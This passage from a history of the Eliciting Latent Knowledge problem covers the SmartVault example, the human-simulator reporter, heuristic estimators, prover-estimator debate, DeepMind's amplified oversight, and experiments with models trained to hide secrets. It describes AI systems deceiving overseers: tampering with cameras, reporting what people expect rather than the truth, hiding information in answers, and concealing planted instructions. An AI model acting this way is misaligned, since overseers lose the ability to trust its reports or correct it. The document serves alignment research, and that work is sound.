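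His main worry was the model he had called BAD in 2020, which predicts which answer its trainers will score highly and gives that answer. He now called this the *instrumental* model, and the honest one the *intended* model. If someone is going to blackmail Alice tomorrow and will hide it well, the intended model reports the blackmail, while the instrumental model gives the answer that people who never noticed it would give.

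### May: making honesty pay for itself

In May, in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano tried to remove the instrumental model's two advantages, which he had found in 2020. The model scores better wherever people mislabel the data, and it may be shorter because it only looks up what people will write down and needs no rules for translating its picture of the world into English.

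He illustrated the difference in length with an example in which the picture of the world takes N bits, where N is a trillion, the translation rules take 10,000 bits, and the lookup takes 1,000. The instrumental model then takes N + 1,000 bits and the intended model takes N + 10,000.

His first step was to make the translation rules earn back their length. Rules for using English correctly also describe how people use English, so a model that has the rules shouldn't need to describe those people's language separately. He proposed a model with two output stages, or heads, one that translates and one that predicts what people will say. Both use the same picture of the world, which training fills in as follows:

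1. It specifies both heads and half of the picture, leaving out how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. It fills in the rest, keeping only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answered correctly. If only one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions of the people uses language correctly, this condition saves 10,000 bits, and the second half takes N/2 − 10,000.

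The total is N + 1,000, the same as for the instrumental model. Honesty no longer costs anything extra, but nothing favors it either.

The second step was to give honest answering an advantage. Developers label some cases, including ones that a single person gets wrong, with a more careful process that uses extra cameras, many people's answers and help from AI. A model that predicts one person's answers fails on those cases. A model could predict the careful process instead, but Christiano supposed that this would take 2,000 bits, because the process includes AI helpers about as complex as the model itself. Under what he called a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions", the shortest combination that fits the data pairs an honest head with one that predicts the single person's answers.

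The last step was to remove any labeling error that the model could detect. If neither the people nor the model detects a hidden chair, a wrong count does little harm. But an error that only the model detects favors the instrumental model, and in a large dataset even a small advantage of this kind is eventually enough for training to select it. Christiano suggested that people compare pairs of answers and judge only when they are sure that one is worse.

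He doubted that the details would survive. Making the two heads identical always satisfies the agreement condition, so the condition can save at most as many bits as the translation uses. In his next post he wrote that he didn't think he had succeeded. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of joint work with him, identified many more problems and ways to patch some of them.

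### June: when the AI and people divide up the world differently

The May argument relied on the AI already having a model of people that it could reuse. In June, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* described a case where training might favor human answers even if the AI had no other reason to predict people.

Suppose a person thinks of the world as being in some state s, such as an arrangement of solid objects. P gives the probability that the person assigns to each state, and O(s) is what a camera would show in that state. The AI has its own states s′, perhaps arrangements of tiny parts, with its own P′ and O′. A translation c turns the AI's states into the person's, and Answer turns beliefs about the person's states into a reply in English. For a question q and a video ω, there are two ways to reply:

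IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer works out which of the AI's states would explain the video and translates them. HumanAnswer works out what a person would conclude from the video. If hackers make the camera show a cat in an empty room, and the AI's model represents the hack, IntendedAnswer reports the hack and HumanAnswer reports a cat.

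IntendedAnswer has to specify c, which could be very long, while HumanAnswer has to specify the person's model of the world. People may have arrived at that model by looking for a simple account of what they see, so it may be close to the shortest such account. There is no similar reason for c to be short. Christiano therefore thought it very plausible that the May method would still select HumanAnswer, though he was not very confident in the argument.

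He also asked whether a correct translation would be good enough, since c throws away anything that people have no concept for. For example, tiny machines might be influencing people's decisions, and an honest answer in human terms would leave them out. He tentatively thought this was acceptable, because events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand, and someone could ask about those consequences. This left corrupted cameras as the problem to solve, and the next version centered on one.

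### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its current name, usually shortened to ELK, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report replaced the June post.

In their example, an AI called the SmartVault protects a diamond by controlling a building full of machinery that its owner doesn't know how to operate. A *predictor* takes a camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera would record next. A search tries many sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people. A sequence that keeps robbers out produces a good video, but so does one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

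To predict that video correctly, the predictor must account for the picture. The owner wants to use this knowledge, so developers add a *reporter*, a second output stage that takes the predictor's internal calculations as input and answers questions about them. They train it on cases where people can tell what happened, including clumsy attempts at tampering.

For their main test case, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on certain others. Two very different reporters could then come out of training:

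- The *direct translator* takes the values in the predictor's network and converts them into values in the human network. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

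Suppose a robber puts a perfect video of the room in front of the camera and takes the diamond away in a van. The predictor's network assigns a probability of 0.97 to the diamond being in the van. The direct translator converts this location to "outside the vault", so it answers "No" when asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

The human simulator starts from the video, which shows the diamond. Suppose people believe that one robbery in ten succeeds, that one success in a hundred leaves a flawless video, and that a failed robbery always does. Given a flawless video, they would put the probability of theft at

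(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1 in 900. The human simulator answers "Yes", although the predictor on which it is built has the diamond in a van.

Nothing in training distinguishes the two:

| Case | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: no robbery | diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Training: clumsy tampering | picture slips, pedestal is empty | No | No |
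| Later: perfect tampering | diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

An owner who relies on the human simulator is no better off than one who relies on the camera alone, because actions that deceive the camera still get a perfect score in the search.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game with two roles. A *builder* proposes a training strategy, and a *breaker* describes a possible world in which it might fail, for example one where the predictor reasons with an unfamiliar Bayes net. The builder explains what the reporter should do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder then has to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or propose a new strategy.

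The breaker wins by describing a clear failure. The model must understand the question, its answer must be plainly wrong, and it must know that the answer is wrong. For example, a model meets all three conditions if it uses the fact that a fake has replaced the diamond to predict correctly what the camera will show, and then denies the replacement. The breaker doesn't have to show that such a world is likely. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method that worked for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning, so they wanted one that works whatever a model learns. They could also test an idea much faster on paper than in an experiment.

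### Why better-informed overseers are not enough

The human simulator copies what people believe, so an obvious remedy is to give those people better beliefs. Christiano and colleagues began with a human operator who runs the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that people could find. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong.

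The breaker answers with a reporter that reasons as well as possible in human terms. It checks all hundred flaws, finds the one the operator used and passes training. It fails later, when the AI attacks the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

AI assistants could help people learn such facts, and for this Christiano and colleagues turned to amplification, debate and a related scheme called recursive reward modeling. They set aside every known difficulty with these schemes, including the obfuscated arguments of 2020, and assumed that the assistants do science as well as they can and describe the results honestly. Under these assumptions, the operator can devise and correctly label attacks that no unaided person would understand.

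Even these overseers fail in a counterexample where they need more computation than the predictor to acquire the same knowledge. The predictor learned by gradient descent, the standard procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, while its overseers learn by proposing explanations and testing them. There is no particular reason for the two processes to acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does.

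A solution has to be competitive, so the assistants get only a limited computing budget. Suppose that training the predictor takes one unit of computation, and that training assistants able to teach people everything it knows would take a hundred. With a budget of two units, there will still be things the predictor knows and people don't. A reporter that simulates these people will pass every test they can set, but fail on an attack that exploits something they don't know.

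Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a builder could undermine the counterexample by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn, but they didn't see how to make that argument. It would have to establish much of what Christiano had hoped in 2019 to show about HCH, with similar resources.

The last attempt to improve the overseer in "Eliciting latent knowledge" was imitative generalization, the 2020 scheme for learning a better prior, in which people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. This could give people what gradient descent had learned without their having to rediscover it. But the best model might have no variable for a diamond or a robber, so people could use it to predict every pixel of the video and still not know whether the diamond was there.

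People looking for the right match would at least have the model in front of them. Christiano and colleagues compared this to receiving the computer code for our universe from aliens who are simulating it. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the code themselves, but once they had it, they might find themselves in it within a few years, and the right match might then seem obvious. This is the same idea as the 2019 bridging hypothesis. The report could not specify how people would recognize a correct match, and without a way to recognize one, a search may return the human simulator.

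### Penalizing the human simulator

If better labels can't separate the two reporters, developers could try to penalize something about how the human simulator works. The report considers several penalties:

- **Length.** The human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, while the direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. But the translator gets longer as the predictor grows, and the simulator doesn't. For a large enough predictor, the simulator is shorter.
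- **Computation.** The direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to reason from the video. This helps only if the training cases are hard enough to make that reasoning expensive. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of cases that would work.
- **Use of late results.** The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs. The human simulator normally has to wait for the video. But suppose that a robber first rigs the camera and only then decides whether to steal. What people will believe is settled before the truth is, so a reporter in a hurry will report the belief.
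- **Inconsistency.** People could compare answers across many similar cases, where a simulator's stories might not fit together. A bad reporter could instead aim to look consistent under every check that people can apply, and this might still take less work than translating.

Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful despite this. They had first thought the core of the problem was finding any penalty that favored the direct translator, and several of their ideas now seemed to do so in the simplest cases. Christiano gave about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25 percent chance that a major advance would change their view of the problem within a year.

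*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also describes a plan for handling a powerful AI at short notice. The plan is to train many reporters in different ways and treat an action as suspect if any one of them reports tampering, while pushing amplification and debate as far as possible to improve the labels. A better-informed overseer would therefore still be useful, even though it couldn't solve the worst case.

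### The prize contest

ARC opened the game to outsiders in January and February 2022. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entries to address any counterexample ARC had already posted. By January 14, ARC had received 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and it awarded 8 of them a total of $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in total. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC awarded prizes to proposals that seemed to overcome the counterexamples already listed, then described new counterexamples for the main families of entries.

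The largest group of prizewinners wanted to train the reporter to be useful to a second AI, for example by helping that AI guess the predictor's internal state. An honest description of the world should be more useful for this than a human simulator's answers. But a reporter can hide information in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people are unsure about. Even if developers prevent the simple versions of this, the reporter could encode information in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

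One entry revived Christiano's June idea that a correct translation should be continuous. Suppose that in a series of robberies, the robber raises a fake screen in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and people see nothing. The direct translator's answers barely change across the series, but the human simulator's switch suddenly from "stolen" to "safe". ARC objected that the predictor might not store similar situations in similar ways. If it stores sentences, adding the word "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes the situation described.

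ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

### How ELK differs from universality

Christiano and colleagues hardly mention the earlier work. They explain that ARC was focusing on ELK because Christiano had studied the obstacles to amplification and debate, and thought the most severe ones remained even if those schemes worked. A footnote to this explanation has a reading list that includes his posts on informed oversight and on universality. An appendix compares ELK with several related problems, including matching an AI's concepts to human ones, making AI truthful and interpreting networks, but not with informed oversight or universality.

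By one account, Christiano began with the danger that training might produce a capable agent with its own goals. He considered using imitative generalization to "learn what the agent knows" instead of learning the agent, and the problem of matching concepts then emerged as the main obstacle.

Universality requires the overseer's own beliefs to be at least as good as the model's. ELK instead places the requirement on a reporter trained together with the model, so the overseer can remain ignorant of how a camera attack works as long as the reporter answers "No" when asked whether the diamond is there. In the terms used in 2019, a successful reporter would be an ascription procedure that somebody can run in practice. An overseer could use its answers to reward actions, as informed oversight requires, at least where people can ask about the relevant facts.

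ELK also covers less of what a model knows. A universal overseer has to match every belief that any reasonable procedure ascribes to the model. Christiano and colleagues restricted themselves to *narrow* elicitation, which covers only questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. Suppose Bob picks a random number and says 7 because of tiny machines in his brain that people have no concept of. The reporter is allowed to call this chance. But if Bob has lost the part of his brain that remembers facts, and a machine makes him say that Paris is the capital of France, the reporter must not say that he learned it in school. If the model knew about the machines, a universal overseer would have to know about them in both cases.

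The report justifies accepting this gap with the reason Christiano gave in June, that hidden events matter through consequences people understand. It expresses the hope that narrow answers are enough to keep people safe while they learn more, so that they can leave harder questions to their future selves. If narrow answers are not enough, a solution to ELK could leave out something dangerous that universality would have covered.

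ELK also changed the standard of success. Universality depends on an observer's trust, which can be misplaced. In ELK, a single plausible case of a model hiding what it knows is enough to defeat a strategy, regardless of what anyone expected, so people can agree on failures much more easily. The standard still relies on human judgment, because Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge and made people the final judges of whether a model "really knew" something. A strategy passes when capable people have tried hard to break it and failed, which is weaker evidence of success than the proof that a definition was supposed to make possible.

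### Whether there is anything to translate

All of this assumes that a direct translation exists. A reader of the May post had already objected that there may be no "real" answer for a model to give, only answers that people find more or less useful. Christiano replied that nobody had a precise general definition of an honest answer, but that some answers are clearly wrong. If a model reports that no one entered a data center when it knows that someone went in and altered the surveillance logs, one can look for the cause of that error without first defining truth.

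The report also concedes that there is no precise way to specify what the translation should do, "or even why we should expect" it to exist. It offers the intuition that the predictor's model and the human model both predict well, presumably because each corresponds to the same reality, so one could translate from the predictor's model to reality and then from reality to the human model.

This works less well when the human model is partly wrong. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its users blame miasma, or bad air. Ten guests at a party fall ill, and someone asks whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues thought "yes" was roughly the right answer if the guests had flu, because the users' word refers to something real that makes people fall ill together. "Yes" would be wrong if someone had poisoned the guests. But they considered the concept too vague for a fair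 test, and would not have counted a mistake about it against a training strategy.

They also argued that research could proceed without a general answer. A breaker can choose cases where the right translation is obvious, and every strategy they knew of failed in some such case. One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. If a strategy passed all the clear cases, a breaker could move on to unclear ones.

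This is a good reason to work on the clear cases first, but it gives little assurance about real networks. Christiano and colleagues were most worried about models whose concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones, and which people might not even recognize as concepts. A correct translation is hardest to define for those models, so a reporter could give a false answer without anyone being able to show that the model contained the true one.

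## 2022 to 2026: attempts to find out what a model knows

From 2022, most work on the problem had narrower goals than finding a definition or a training method that would cover every possible model. Some researchers looked for a mathematical account of why a model produces an output, or tried to repair debate so that a dishonest debater could not hide a mistake. Others experimented on language models in which they had planted secrets. The underlying question had not changed. In December 2022, Christiano explained that he was working on cases where an AI that makes plans implicitly understands something about their consequences, but the AI that evaluates the plans doesn't use that understanding. In his sketch, the two AIs were outputs of one network and saw the same data.

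### Arguments that fall short of proof

An explanation of a model's output doesn't have to be in human terms, so it might avoid the translation that ELK seems to need. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) took a first step toward such explanations by studying arguments that support an estimate without proving it.

Mathematicians often use such arguments. Near 22,000, about one integer in ten is prime. If nothing connects "x is prime" with "x + 2 is prime", the natural guess is that both hold for one x in a hundred. This guess relies on the *presumption of independence*, which treats two events as unrelated unless there is information about how they are related. New arguments can overturn this default. A prime above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and twice as likely to be prime as a random integer. All the known corrections together raise the estimate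 by about 30 percent. For x and x + 1, the same default also gives one in a hundred, but they can't both be prime when x is above 2, because one of them is always even.

A circuit of logic gates is a little more like a neural network. In one of their examples, three random bits feed a few gates, and the last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does. Each of those gates outputs 1 with a probability of 3/8. If they were independent, the probability of a final 1 would be

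(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64 ≈ 0.47.

But the two gates share an input and usually agree, so the true probability is 2/8. Someone who points out the shared input has given a reason to lower the estimate.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It would generalize a proof checker, which gives no verdict until someone supplies a valid proof. They listed six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six, and their best attempt often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

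An estimator like this could provide information about failures too rare to find by testing. One hard case for worst-case guarantees was a model that misbehaves only when it reads a text with an all-zero fingerprint. Under the presumption of independence, each 256-bit string has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of an all-zero SHA-256 output. There are 2²⁵⁶ such strings, so the chance that at least one has this output is about 63 percent. Random testing would need about 2²⁵⁶ samples to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹².

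### Detecting an unusual cause

The most important proposed use for oversight is detecting when a model's output has an unusual cause. Suppose the SmartVault has two cameras, and in the training cases the predictor expects each to show the diamond 90 percent of the time. Both show it together about 90 percent of the time, rather than the 81 percent expected if the cameras were independent, so the agreement needs an explanation. Analysts find that both predictions depend on one quantity v inside the predictor. When v is low, each camera shows a diamond by accident in only one case in a hundred.

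Suppose the search produces a plan for which v is low but both cameras show the diamond. Under the analysts' explanation, this happens in about one in 10,000 cases with low v. The overseer can therefore reject the plan without knowing that v stands for the diamond's presence or how someone tampered with the cameras.

This removes the need for a direct translator, but the overseer would also reject a plan that protects the diamond in some new way if v doesn't register it. Somebody also has to find the explanation. A heuristic estimator considers only the arguments it receives, so its estimates are no more sophisticated than those arguments.

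### Errors that nobody can predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its running example is the sum of twenty digits, the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without further information, the estimate for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. The true sum is 78, so the first proof moved the estimate the wrong way, but nobody could have predicted that beforehand. If an estimator expects its next estimate to be 90.5, its current estimate should already be 90.5.

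Let 𝔾(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y in light of a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The condition, which they named *iterated estimation*, is

𝔾(𝔾(Y | Π) | Π′) = 𝔾(Y | Π′).

Christiano's 2019 formula for epistemic dominance looks much the same:

𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ] = 𝔼[X | Φ].

In both, a party with limited information predicts a second party's estimate of a quantity, and that prediction must equal the first party's own estimate of the quantity. The observer who has learned Φ corresponds to the estimator with the smaller set of arguments, and the overseer to the estimator with the larger set.

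The two conditions are similar, but dominance was meant to test whether the overseer had learned what the agent knew, while iterated estimation, the 2024 condition, assumes that the second party already has everything the first has. It applies only if the larger set of arguments contains the smaller one. This excludes the case where the first party has the proof about √101 and the second has no arguments, so the first estimates the sum at 90.5 and knows that the second will say 90. The most important case in 2019 was of this kind: an observer who has learned that the agent suspects a backdoor sees that the overseer's estimate is too low.

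A second condition in the 2024 paper, *error orthogonality*, comes closer to the work that Φ did. It says that the error in one estimate must be uncorrelated with any other estimate that rests on the same arguments or fewer. In the batch of servers from 2019, where the trusted agent says 0.9 for half of them and 0.1 for the rest and the overseer always says 0.5, the overseer's average error is zero. Multiplying each error by the agent's estimate before averaging gives

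½ × 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ × 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.16,

and a result other than zero means that the overseer could improve by listening to the agent. But error orthogonality again covers only estimates whose arguments the overseer already has, so as written it would not require this overseer to learn anything from the agent.

Christiano and colleagues also saw a trivial way to satisfy iterated estimation: an estimator could recognize when it is being asked to estimate its own later estimate, and return its current one. They were unsure whether an estimator that did this could also meet the other requirements. The conditions are also little help in designing an estimator, because they are about its guesses at its own output.

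They therefore tried an objective version, in which errors must average out to zero over a known range of problems, even when weighted by simple predictors of the answer. This version ran into problems in both test cases. In the first, on products of correlated random quantities, they proved that finding an accurate linear estimator, the simplest kind, is at least as hard as a class of counting problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. In the second, they estimated the permanent of a matrix, a number computed like the determinant but with every sign positive. The accurate estimator sometimes gave a negative answer for a matrix of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. They concluded that the objective approach was unlikely to succeed, and left open whether any formal version of the principle matches people's intuitions.

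The program also relies on an unproven assumption that Christiano had tried to avoid in 2019. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparent outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Christiano and colleagues named this intuition as an important motivation and restated it as the claim that any mathematical expression, which would include the output of a trained network, has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. Shimi similarly conjectured that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation. Neither principle limits how much work it could take to find the explanation.

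### An opponent who only has to give odds

Unpredictable errors also turned out to be useful for debate. The obstacle in 2020 was that a dishonest debater could spread one mistake over so many steps that neither side could find it. One later protocol avoided this by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, which gives up much of debate's efficiency. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still follows a single path through the argument but changes the second debater's task. A *prover* defends a claim by splitting it up, and an *estimator* only assigns probabilities and never has to point to a mistake.

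1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The prover earns something if its answer agrees with a random draw from that probability.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims. It also states whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. A random draw from these probabilities implies an answer to the original claim. If the answer differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains by the size of the gap and the estimator loses as much. If the prover named the wrong direction, it loses instead.
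4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that one.
5. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Under the old rules, the honest debater had to find it. Now the estimator can consistently say that the claim is false, that each subclaim has a 0.9 chance of being true, and that exactly one of them is false. If the estimator had treated the subclaims as independent, the probability that all ten were true would have been about 0.35, and the prover could have pointed out the inconsistency. The prover then picks a subclaim, which is probably true, and gains at most 0.1 from the estimator's doubt about it. If the prover does the same with that subclaim, the next error is about 0.01.

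The proof shows that there is always an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. This is close to the condition Taylor proposed in 2016, which computing power alone could not meet in her toy problems. In the new protocol, the estimator can query the prover's strategy many times and has to match the truth only on average over a range of questions.

### The price of stability

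An honest prover can also lose, because an estimator can raise a small doubt about every subclaim. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose two thirds of the studies do. The claim becomes false if a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favorable ones, change from favorable to unfavorable. If those are chosen at random, each favorable study changes with a probability of 1/4 and the conclusion changes with certainty, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps to be right is much more fragile. If each step has a 1 percent chance of error and the errors never coincide, the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100.

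An honest prover needs a stable argument to win. The guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument is rejected whether it is true or false. This failure is safe, but it gives up part of what universality requires. Both debaters may know that a claim is true but have no stable argument for it, and the human judge will then not come to believe it. An observer who learned that the debaters knew the answer would trust them over the judge, so the judge doesn't dominate them. The honest prover must also be able to answer every subquestion in its argument, which excludes intuitions that have a long record of being right but no justification that anyone can break into parts.

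With six subclaims at each of five levels and ρ equal to 2, a plain recursive debate in which the opponent picks subclaims at random would catch a single hidden flaw about once in 6⁵ = 7,776 debates. The number of debates the new protocol needs to give a useful training signal grows like 2⁵ = 32. But to guarantee correct answers more than 95 percent of the time in this case, the theorem requires that the prover's method of splitting questions be answerable on all but about one question in 6,400, and stable on all but about one in 6,400.

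The estimator may also need much more computation than the prover. The proof's upper limit on the estimator's size includes a factor of q × 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 1.6 million when q is 6. A real estimator might need far less, but the limit is far above the tenfold overhead Christiano was willing to accept in 2019. The proof also gives no procedure for building the estimator, since each step of the construction requires knowing the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator as good.

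The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list further gaps, including systematic mistakes by the human judges and the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims. They also left how to train language models this way to future experiments.

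### Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to handle AI that performs at the level of the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its first line of defense against a misaligned model starts with *amplified oversight*, a version of informed oversight that aims to use AI systems to help people identify the reasons behind an AI's output. For example, two copies of a model can look for flaws in each other's work, so that if one introduces a subtle flaw, the other explains it to the judge. Rohin Shah, who wrote the 2020 commentary on universality, is the plan's first author, and Jonah Brown-Cohen, who is also part of this history, was a core contributor.

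The plan defines misalignment as a system *knowingly* causing harm against its developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny although the system knows they are wrong. Shah and colleagues use "know" so broadly that it covers a model with an instinctive bias and one that training has led to honestly believe that some harmful action is good. Christiano took a similar approach in 2019, when he counted the beliefs that any reasonable ascription procedure would find.

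Their standard of success is lower than ELK's, however. They assume that capabilities won't jump suddenly relative to the resources that go into AI, so a method only has to work for the next few steps in scale, and researchers can test it as they go. For ELK, Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that works no matter what a model learns.

A critic of the plan objected that an AI judge, unlike a human one, can't be assumed to be trying to find the truth, because making it do so is part of what the method is supposed to achieve. One answer is to let each generation of models judge the next. The critic replied that no fully aligned model exists to start from, and that each generation would be at most as well aligned as the one before. A defender thought alignment could either improve or decline between generations. It could improve because a more capable model can find more of the situations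 in which it would misbehave, and developers can then train its successor on them. Even if the defender is right, a judge from an earlier generation will often know less than the model it judges, and will need some way to find out what that model knows.

### Looking for truth without labels

One way to find out what a model knows would be to read the answer directly from its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. The best-known early attempt was contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. They gave a language model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They then searched the activations for a direction that assigned the two versions probabilities adding up to 1, without putting both near one half. Truth fits this pattern because exactly one of the two answers is correct. The search needed no labeled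 answers, so human mistakes could not get in through the labels.

Many other features behave this way. A character who gives her opinion in the text agrees with exactly one of the two versions, and so does a typical human reader, whose beliefs a human simulator reports. In 2023 other researchers found that such methods can pick out a prominent feature unrelated to what the model knows.

### Secrets that researchers planted

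In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Because the researchers had chosen the facts, they could check whether an elicitation method had found one.

- **Taboo.** The model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", and never says it. The word appears nowhere in its training conversations.
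- **User gender.** The model gives advice that fits a user of one gender, and says that it doesn't know the user's gender.
- **Hidden instruction.** Each prompt includes an instruction in Base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. The model follows the instruction without revealing it.

A second, smaller model acted as the auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for and had one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction. The researchers measured how much each elicitation method improved those guesses.

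The most effective method needed no access to the model's inner workings. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This method and a similar one, in which the model wrote the user's next message, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the gender and the hidden instruction. Both worked poorly on Taboo, where training had strongly suppressed the English word, but did noticeably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

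Methods that read the activations also helped, but less. One of them, the logit lens, treats a middle layer as if it were the last, to see which words the model is closest to predicting. The same readings from a model without the secret gave the auditor almost no help, which is good evidence that the useful readings came from the secret. When someone asked for the secret outright, however, the model could refuse without using it, and the activations then often showed nothing about it. An ELK-style reporter would face the same difficulty whenever a model knows a fact but isn't using it.

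The results also depended on how the researchers trained the secrets into the models. In an earlier draft, they trained the Taboo and gender models only on data related to the secret. This constantly biased the activations toward the secret, and methods that read the activations worked unrealistically well on Taboo. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data removed this advantage.

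### Models that answer questions about activations

Overseers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than before. This makes it more important to be able to find out what a model knows from its activations.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about a model's activations. Their *activation oracle* is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. A researcher records activations from the original model, scales them to a suitable size and adds them to the oracle's own activations at certain positions in a prompt. The rest of the prompt is a question in English, such as "Is this statement true?"

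The training used about a million examples, all with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions the original model had received, and others were simple classifications, such as whether a review was positive. In a third task, the oracle predicted the words just before or after the passage the activations came from, which provides unlimited training examples without human labels. Training an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model took 90 hours on one advanced chip, or less on several, so the cost of training is not an obstacle.

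The researchers then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets, which the training had not included. On Taboo, an oracle found the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads activations. On the hidden instruction, it scored 59 percent, compared with 52. On two of the three secrets, it did at least as well as the best methods without access to activations.

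In another test, an oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training, measured on the same harmless prompt. It could often identify the subject of that training, such as risky financial advice, and performed about as well as earlier interpretability methods.

An activation oracle is trained only on questions with known answers, which is close to the simple strategy that Christiano tried to find failures in in 2021. The secret-word test gives some support for the hope that the oracle will also answer other questions correctly. A person who saw only the prompt would not know the word, so an oracle that reported what such a person believes could not have found it. But the oracle finds an ordinary English word only one time in five.

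### Why planted secrets are the easy case

The secrets in these tests are things that people already have words for. A language model has learned the word "gold" long before anyone trains it to hide it, so the extra training only has to connect a familiar concept to a new task. These tests therefore don't require translating the model's concepts into human ones, whereas in the hard version of ELK the model may use terms that match no human concept.

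Checking is also easier. The researchers could tune their methods on examples with known answers, for instance to choose a layer or the wording of a question, and the auditor knew roughly what it was looking for. An overseer who suspects that an AI has found a way to corrupt the cameras would have neither advantage.

Cywiński and colleagues pointed out that their planted secrets came from a single round of extra training. A secret that emerges during long training that includes reinforcement learning might be spread more widely through the network and be harder to find. The labels used to train the oracles also gave the model no incentive to imitate human mistakes, since people knew every answer.

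### Explanations that a second model can decode

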